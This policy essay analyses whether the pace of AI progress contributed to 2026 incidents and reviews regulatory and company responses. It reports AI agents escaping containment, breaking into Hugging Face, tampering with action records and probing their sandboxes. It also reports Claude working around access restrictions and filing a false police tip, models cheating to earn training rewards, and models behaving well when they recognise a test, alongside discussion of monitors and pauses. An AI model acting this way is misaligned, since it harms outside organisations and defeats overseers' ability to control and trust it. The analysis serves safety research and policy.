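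OpenAI's figures also point to the impossible tasks as a cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software | A team noticed forbidden internet access at about this time |
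| June 26–27 | Took control of that service | Traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service | Took it offline, discovered the takeover and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again | Restarted its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |
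| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the test and linked its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | | Disclosed the incident |
| July 25 | | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

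Only OpenAI has described what its staff knew and when. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their investigation did not cover its response. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had reason to word its account carefully (California sued it over the break-in in November, the Los Angeles Times reported), but the dates it published reflect poorly on the company.

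The agents worked fast, which is different from AI progress being fast. Agents of the same ability would have worked just as quickly if OpenAI had taken five years to build them. These agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to gaining administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in.

OpenAI also had warnings, the first more than six weeks before the break-in. On June 27, responders learned that agents were using a message board and the internal service to move around the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board even after responders discovered the takeover on July 5. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Staff at a slower company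 could have made the same misjudgements.

A slower pace would still have given OpenAI longer to correct them. At the recent rate, time horizons grow by about a third in 46 days, the time between the first warning and the break-in. If progress were five times slower, the same growth would take 230 days. The extra six months would have helped only if somebody had used them to follow up on the warning.

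The pace of training may have mattered more. The agents that set up a new message board on July 8 ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and its internet access were available. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs behind this model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply. If OpenAI had paused training for a few weeks in late May to investigate, the model might not have learned these behaviours.

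If OpenAI had built the same model over five years with the same flawed tasks, leaky service and response to warnings, the agents would probably still have broken out. To prevent that, slower development would have had to change at least one of those three conditions.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

On July 18, five days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip was sent, and published its report on October 9.

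That report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of behaviour, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past one tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

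Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Fast progress explains little about the false tip itself. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the company had nine months to study it between its public release in October 2025 and the tip. A rule against submitting forms on real websites would have prevented the tip at any pace of development.

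The delay in discovering a fault is more relevant to speed. Time horizons now grow about 1.7-fold in 81 days. A developer that takes 81 days to discover a fault may already have trained stronger models in the same way. If progress were slower, the same delay would affect fewer new models.

Another case took even longer to find. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had accessed other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a fourth case from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time of that discovery, Anthropic had built stronger models, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. All four happened in tests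 built by the same outside partner, which had accidentally left the tests connected to the internet while telling Claude that it was offline.

Anthropic finished the larger search by September 9, within weeks of finding the fourth case. It could presumably have searched much earlier if it had known that these tests were connected to the internet, so the seven-month delay came more from a failure to look than from a lack of time.

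### Training tasks produced faster than staff could check them

The clearest evidence that haste itself caused problems comes from Anthropic's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards for success. A flawed environment may reward cheating or contain a task that the model can't complete honestly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started cheating to earn rewards.

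By spring, Anthropic was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them", according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). People had to judge every environment that the automated checks flagged, and they couldn't keep up. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them.

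Anthropic then tested whether such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. Training on flawed environments can therefore make a model much more dangerous without first making it much more capable, which counts against the blunter level-only view. But flawed environments make up a much smaller share of ordinary training, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic suspects they played some part.

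This is the same mechanism as in the earlier queue example, but with training environments waiting for checks instead of capability steps waiting for assessment. More reviewers could have shortened the queue without slowing anything else. The freeze didn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

Another large effort at Anthropic that spring shows that attention can be scarcer than time. In early April, the company concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met their targets. But the company admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where Claude had gained access to other organisations'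 systems.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026, and these halts are the closest we have to an observed test of what extra time achieves. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them individually. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives a second reason for the slowdown. Early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

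| Change | Where it stood on August 18 |
|---|---|
| Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless staff can rule out danger within 30 minutes | In force |
| Isolate risky research jobs from the internet and from one another | Under way, with many jobs still paused |
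| Collect more evidence of alignment before the largest planned training run | Unfinished, with the run on hold |

OpenAI expanded the monitoring quickly because it already used similar monitoring on its internal coding agents. It had to extend the method to more jobs and pay for the computing power, which is roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Isolating the research jobs took longer because engineers had to move and strengthen them separately. Nobody had a ready-made way to show that the next model was aligned, and nobody developed one in the two weeks.

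OpenAI claims in its technical report that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying this incident. An alert alone also isn't enough, because in June staff received one and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter as much as the monitoring.

The monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which doesn't always reflect their real motives (Fortune, 2026). The July agents wrote openly about their plans, even while tampering with the records of their actions, but a later model may not. METR and Redwood Research later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

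The August changes didn't stop every escape. On September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI may have made some of these changes after the pause.

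The halts suggest that a week or two is enough to cut connections, extend existing monitoring and set rules for stopping work. That is too short to secure a large research network, as the September escape showed, or to establish that a new model is aligned. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it kept its largest run on hold after the August pause ended.

We can't tell from the halts how much safer OpenAI became. At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of ordinary safety research would lower all later hazard by about 4%, far too little to detect from a handful of incidents. OpenAI also changed its monitoring, security and training around the same time, so nobody can credit an improvement to pausing alone. OpenAI might have made many of the same changes without pausing if it had assigned enough people to them, though the models would have kept running under weak controls in the meantime.

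Anthropic doesn't provide a clear comparison, because both companies were running faster in some areas and pausing in others. In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But it had stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and had briefly halted its internal hacking tests while it installed a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

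### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, these incidents happened because AI systems advanced faster than the controls on them. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments is direct evidence for this. OpenAI had not yet extended its monitoring to most of its research, and Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection for its tests when it needed several. Once the companies treated these problems as urgent, they fixed many of them within weeks, which suggests that earlier pauses could have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for pacing, which means deliberately moderating the speed of AI progress.

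On the other reading, the incidents resulted from a certain level of capability combined with misalignment or poor containment. The agents were skilled enough to escape and too willing to cheat, and OpenAI's network had flaws they could find. With slower progress, the same combination would have arrived later and caused the same trouble.

The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest hacking tests supports this second reading. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so the model did not have to break out of containment. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Stronger containment would not have changed the model's willingness to act, although cutting off internet access would have prevented the harm.

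The second reading is persuasive about the immediate causes, but it doesn't explain where the misalignment came from. If hurried work leaves more flaws in training, as Anthropic's experience suggests, a model built more slowly might have the same abilities and behave better. The extra time would help only if the developer used it to check its training environments, and a fast developer with enough reviewers might avoid the problem without slowing down.

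GPT-6 Astra did much better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test with planted targets, which is a hint that capability alone doesn't determine behaviour. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the break-in, so any improvement didn't take years. But Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

### Why the cases can't decide between them

Incidents like these are to be expected during rapid progress on either reading, so the incidents alone are no reason to prefer one. Suppose that on both readings, a fast developer has an 80% chance of a serious incident on the way to a certain level of capability. On the first reading, a slow developer's chance is 30%, while on the second it is still 80%. Someone who thought the two readings equally likely should still think so after seeing a fast developer have an incident.

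A slow developer that reached the same level without an incident would be much more informative. One would raise the probability of the first reading from 50% to 78%, and three would raise it to about 98%. No such developer exists. The makers of open-weight models reach each level some months after the leaders because they start from behind, but they progress about as fast.

Counting incidents over time doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic would not have found its fourth case if it had not been preparing records for METR. A rise in reported incidents during the summer of 2026 may partly reflect better searching. The number of runs also matters. The ExploitGym tests in July involved tens of thousands of agents, so behaviour that occurs in a small fraction of runs could produce a large incident, whatever the pace of progress.

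More careful records could allow better comparisons within a single company. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced them. Such logs could show how often staff knew about a fault before they began training the next model, and whether models trained after Anthropic's April freeze misbehave less than equally capable models trained before it. If faults went unfixed mostly because the next training run had already started, that would be evidence that speed added risk. Slowing down would have helped much less if staff mostly missed or dismissed the faults, as they did at OpenAI in June.

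## How quickly companies and governments change their rules

AI companies fixed some of the technical faults behind the 2026 incidents within weeks. Changing the rules that people work under involves more steps, and each one adds to the response time. Somebody has to notice a problem, and people with authority have to agree on its cause. They then have to write a rule, assign staff to it, enforce it and revise it when it stops working.

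### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Some OpenAI models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and passing the law | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
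| Waiting for duties on general-purpose models to begin | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 months | o1, GPT-4.5, o3 |
| Waiting for powers to enforce those duties | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 months | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 |

By OpenAI's numbering, two full generations (GPT-4 and GPT-5) came out between the proposal and the date the enforcement powers took effect. The next generation began 32 days later with GPT-6 Astra. Version numbers are a crude measure of progress, but METR estimates that the longest time horizon also rose roughly 200-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

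The Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The member states added some in December 2022, the European Parliament added its own in June 2023, and the two sides agreed on a full chapter in December 2023. So lawmakers needed only about a year to write this part after taking up the problem. Much of the remaining delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire specialists. Legislators fixed both 12-month waits in 2024, and neither became shorter when AI progress sped up.

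Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Enforcement may start within about five months of the powers taking effect, much faster than any earlier stage.

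In the fixed-endpoint test, a five-year rise in capability would take almost as long as this whole process, while a one-year rise could start and finish during either of the waits.

### California, Congress and the United Nations

California moved faster than the EU, partly because its law requires less. In February 2024, a state senator introduced a frontier AI bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. A narrower law, SB 53, passed a year later and took effect on January 1, 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

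According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks that companies had written voluntarily served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This makes the laws quicker to write, but it also makes them depend on what companies choose to promise. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

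California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, 118 days after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This resembles an ordinary negligence claim, which courts can hear without a new law on AI. Lawsuits therefore give governments a way to respond quickly to dangers that legislators did not foresee, although a final judgment could take years.

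The US Congress has been slower. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that even policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. Some of that delay was intentional. Amodei says Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 because of the evidence dilemma described earlier: rules written before the dangers were clear might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks.

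The harm a slow regulator does depends on whether a product can be released before the regulator acts. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so delay mainly postpones the benefits. Amodei estimates that approval typically takes seven to eight years, and worries that a large number of drugs designed with AI will overload the process. But in most places an AI company can release a model unless a rule forbids it, so delay leaves people exposed to any dangers the model poses.

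On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast for diplomacy. Governments asked for a shared scientific review of AI safety at a summit in November 2023, and its first edition appeared 14 months later, even though it didn't require them to agree on any rules. At the recent pace, time horizons would grow about tenfold during the year Guterres proposes.

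### What companies changed in their own policies

Companies can change their safety policies without a legislature's approval, and Anthropic now does so often. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and didn't revise it for 13 months, but it issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists every change, usually with reasons. OpenAI has had an equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023.

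| Date | Change | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Weaker |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax its limits if a rival releases a similarly risky model | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models and adds regular Risk Reports | Weaker limits, more disclosure |
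| April 2026 | The trust that helps govern Anthropic gains the power to demand outside reviews | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated research | Replaces an unclear test |
| September 2026 | OpenAI proposes safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning | Stronger, if it becomes a rule |

A quick revision can therefore leave people less protected than a slow one. The most important case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version recommends that standard to the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would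 set the pace, though it conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it must do so to match competitors that all have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. Gan's model of competing laboratories predicts the most pressure to hurry in that situation.

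According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also said in its 2025 revision that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. It would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions too, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This second change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier framework measured risk after safeguards were in place, while the new one sorts models by their abilities before safeguards.

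### Tests and thresholds that stopped working

Some rules that look weaker replaced ones that had become hard to apply. Anthropic's first policy required a full evaluation every three months. In October 2024, the company doubled the interval to six months because the schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic (2026) admits that its most recent evaluations at the time were three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The longer interval probably improved each evaluation. But at the recent pace, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold in three, so the same change would now let capabilities grow much more between evaluations.

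By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to show that its models had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said this required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement to argue that the risk is low. A company can adapt an argument to new evidence more easily than a list, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether the company has broken the rule.

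Readers also found a problem with the new threshold, which referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress. In July, it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This narrowed the rule, but it fit the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of runaway acceleration.

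Anthropic declared on November 10, 125 days after the July revision, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself. The threshold is unusual among safety rules in being triggered by speed, which Anthropic chose because it thinks other dangers could develop very quickly once AI doubles the pace of progress. Meeting it requires the company to get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, but does not require it to stop.

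When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached *Critical*, the framework's highest level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that year. On August 7, 2026, nearly 16 months after the revision, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level. On August 18, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

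OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking and described the stronger safeguards this required. The company released the model two days later. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. OpenAI therefore did more to prepare for a Critical model in four weeks than its published framework had done in 16 months. The company had time to write its response earlier, so in this case slower AI progress might only have lengthened the delay before it did the work.

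Better rules also fail if staff misjudge when to apply them. A rule that applies only above some level of capability will be applied too late if staff are slow to recognize that a model has reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

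### Staff and outside reviewers

Staffing is the stage with the least evidence of speeding up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework in July 2026, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, outsiders can read a company's policy much more easily than they can find out who carries it out.

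Outside reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports. In its policy, it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but METR's review, described earlier, appeared at least nine weeks after Anthropic's report. METR was carrying out a much broader assessment at the same time, so a narrower review might be quicker. Even so, building an organisation that can examine a laboratory's private evidence takes longer than rewriting a policy.

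Governments and companies can shorten this stage by putting evaluators in place before they need them. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators won't have to negotiate for access each time a new model arrives.

### The argument from slow adoption

Institutions may have more time to adapt than capability trends suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually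 for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, would need more than good test results before letting a model choose treatments.

If they are right, $v$ in the earlier formula for cumulative hazard should be the speed of adoption. Doubling the speed of capability gain would then add little danger, because people would adopt the new abilities at almost the same rate as before. Regulators could watch each use develop and correct mistakes along the way.

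Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Adoption was above 50% in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to the comparison with personal computers, because opening a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer. They cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

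More recent evidence also suggests that people rely on AI less heavily than the number of users implies. In the comparison described earlier, Naam found that staff at OpenAI and Google gave AI far shorter tasks than METR's trend would predict. So the argument still applies to many harms that depend on businesses handing over important decisions to AI, such as a bank relying on a faulty model to make loan decisions.

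The argument that slow adoption gives regulators time works much less well for dangers inside AI companies, which adopt their own models early and use them heavily. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the main model involved had any customers. Anthropic's policy also treats sabotage as most relevant, in the near term, to systems used inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks gives regulators no extra time to deal with that risk.

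Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can control such systems with ordinary methods like audits, monitoring and limited access. OpenAI's fixes after the break-in mostly used such methods, which supports their view. But someone has to apply them before the danger appears, and the law may not require that. California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In the EU, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

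Slow adoption can also increase danger by delaying protection, for example when hospitals take a long time to install security updates. For hacking, a gap between invention and adoption gives attackers more time than it gives regulators.

### When visible progress speeds institutions up

Rapid progress sometimes makes institutions act sooner. EU member states had begun discussing general-purpose models in 2021. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public attention to these models while the EU was deciding how to regulate them, which made them much harder to leave out of the rules.

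Claude Mythos Preview had a similar effect in 2026. Amodei writes that for years most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app and were hard to persuade that it needed more than light regulation. After Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack, Anthropic moved from supporting transparency to supporting mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. Amodei also noticed that policymakers and other companies were more willing to act. He has an interest in rules that Anthropic is well placed to meet, but the company did change its position.

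Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by late November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic changed its practice before its written rules, since the July version of its policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

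A slow rise in capability might not have provoked any of these responses. Whether that makes slower progress more dangerous depends on what alarms people. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass and staff a law after it becomes alarmed:

| What triggers alarm | One-year climb | Five-year climb |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets halfway to the top level | Law ready 30 months after the top level | Law ready 6 months after the top level |
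| A rapid rise, or else reaching the top level | Law ready 30 months after the top level | Law ready 36 months after the top level |

In both rows, the fast climb alarms the legislature after six months. If legislators respond to a certain level of capability, the slow climb gives them two more years before AI reaches the top. If they respond only to sudden change, they ignore the slow climb until it is over, and the law arrives later than it does in the fast climb.

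The examples fit the first row better. Mythos Preview caused alarm because of what it could do to other people's software, and a model with the same skills would probably have caused alarm even if progress had been slower. ChatGPT was a striking new product, but OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, months before most people had heard of it. These cases suggest that institutions respond to abilities they can see, so developers could prompt earlier action by publicly demonstrating dangerous abilities, without speeding up AI progress.

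## What proposals to slow development assume and are expected to achieve

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that the coming automation of AI research could soon raise capability beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems they build. Its signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

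The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone could sign without thinking that today's pace is too fast. Some went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly increase the harm from misuse and misalignment, and feared that efforts to reduce these risks would fall behind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only if countries did it together and that doing it badly could make things worse.

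The signatories know more than outsiders about unreleased models, so their concern carries some weight as evidence. But the statement doesn't show how much risk they think speed adds.

### One or two years, or many

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he argues, show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He believes a slowdown would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to spend "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reached critical capabilities.

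Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In this argument, speed is dangerous because agents become more capable before anyone has fixed their misalignment.

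*We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, disagreed that there was too little to study at the time, and said researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models. Amodei's argument also raises a doubt about his current proposal. Today's models may be as poor a guide to superintelligence as he thinks the 2023 models were to today's, in which case a slowdown now would teach researchers less than he hopes.

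In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how developers train and test their models and how societies govern them. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei's position as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones.

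The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

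The two sides differ partly because they have different goals. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, one year of ordinary safety research would remove about 64% of all later hazard and two years would remove 87%, but removing 99% would take about four and a half years. Even if both sides agreed about how fast researchers learn, someone who wants a large reduction in risk could be satisfied with a year or two, while someone who wants the risk to be very small would need much longer.

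### Rules about danger and rules about speed

A level rule stops a developer when a model appears too dangerous. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a version in which a company must present a safety case before it deploys a model. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

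A speed rule limits how fast a developer can advance its AI, whether or not anyone has shown that its newest model is dangerous. Examples include a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research and a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to build better ones.

Amodei supports both kinds of rule. He wants governments to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including models that companies use only internally. He also proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

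Westover's main objection to relying on safety cases is that nobody knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Companies might then carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. The problems with evaluations support this worry, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test would have a stronger safety case than one that misbehaves openly, even if the first model were more dangerous.

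Westover also thinks that safety cases could stop development too late, because a company may need longer than it expected to secure its systems or bring rivals into an agreement. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to those rivals than a costly slowdown now.

Even a company that never deploys a dangerous model can increase risk if someone steals its methods and uses them to build one. Westover points out that a safety case about deployment doesn't cover this. The objection is weaker against Amodei's proposal, because he also wants companies to assess security risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.

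Westover adds that auditors could treat companies unequally, or hold back a safe model for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. Safety cases might therefore be too lenient or too strict, and auditors without an agreed method could make both mistakes.

The best defence of level rules comes from the same organisation's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that speed and computing power are only proxies for danger. A regulator that could measure risk well would do better to limit the risk itself. Companies would then have a reason to adopt safer methods, even methods ten times less efficient. They could also move ahead when a safety case was strong, whereas a waiting period delays safe and dangerous models equally. This would give researchers more time with capable models that could help them with safety.

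This would turn the subtler level-only view into regulation. Lifland and colleagues consider it the ideal system if a government can run it well, but warn that it would take longer to prepare and would be more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials. Westover likewise objects to relying on safety cases now, before the science of risk assessment is mature. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, which suggests that a rule based on capability level can slow a company down. But OpenAI imposed that condition on itself and could have dropped it.

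A monthly risk limit allows more total risk the longer development takes. Lifland and colleagues, for example, suggest limiting each company to an existential risk of less than 1% a month. At 1% a month, the one-year climb in the fixed-endpoint test would carry an 11% chance of catastrophe and the five-year climb 45%, so a regulator would also need to limit the total risk.

### What regulators would have to check

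In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates three abilities that help people develop AI safely: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A safety-case rule can't work without good risk evaluation, because auditors have to know when to stop a company. A fixed speed limit depends less on risk evaluation, so it is more useful while evaluations are poor.

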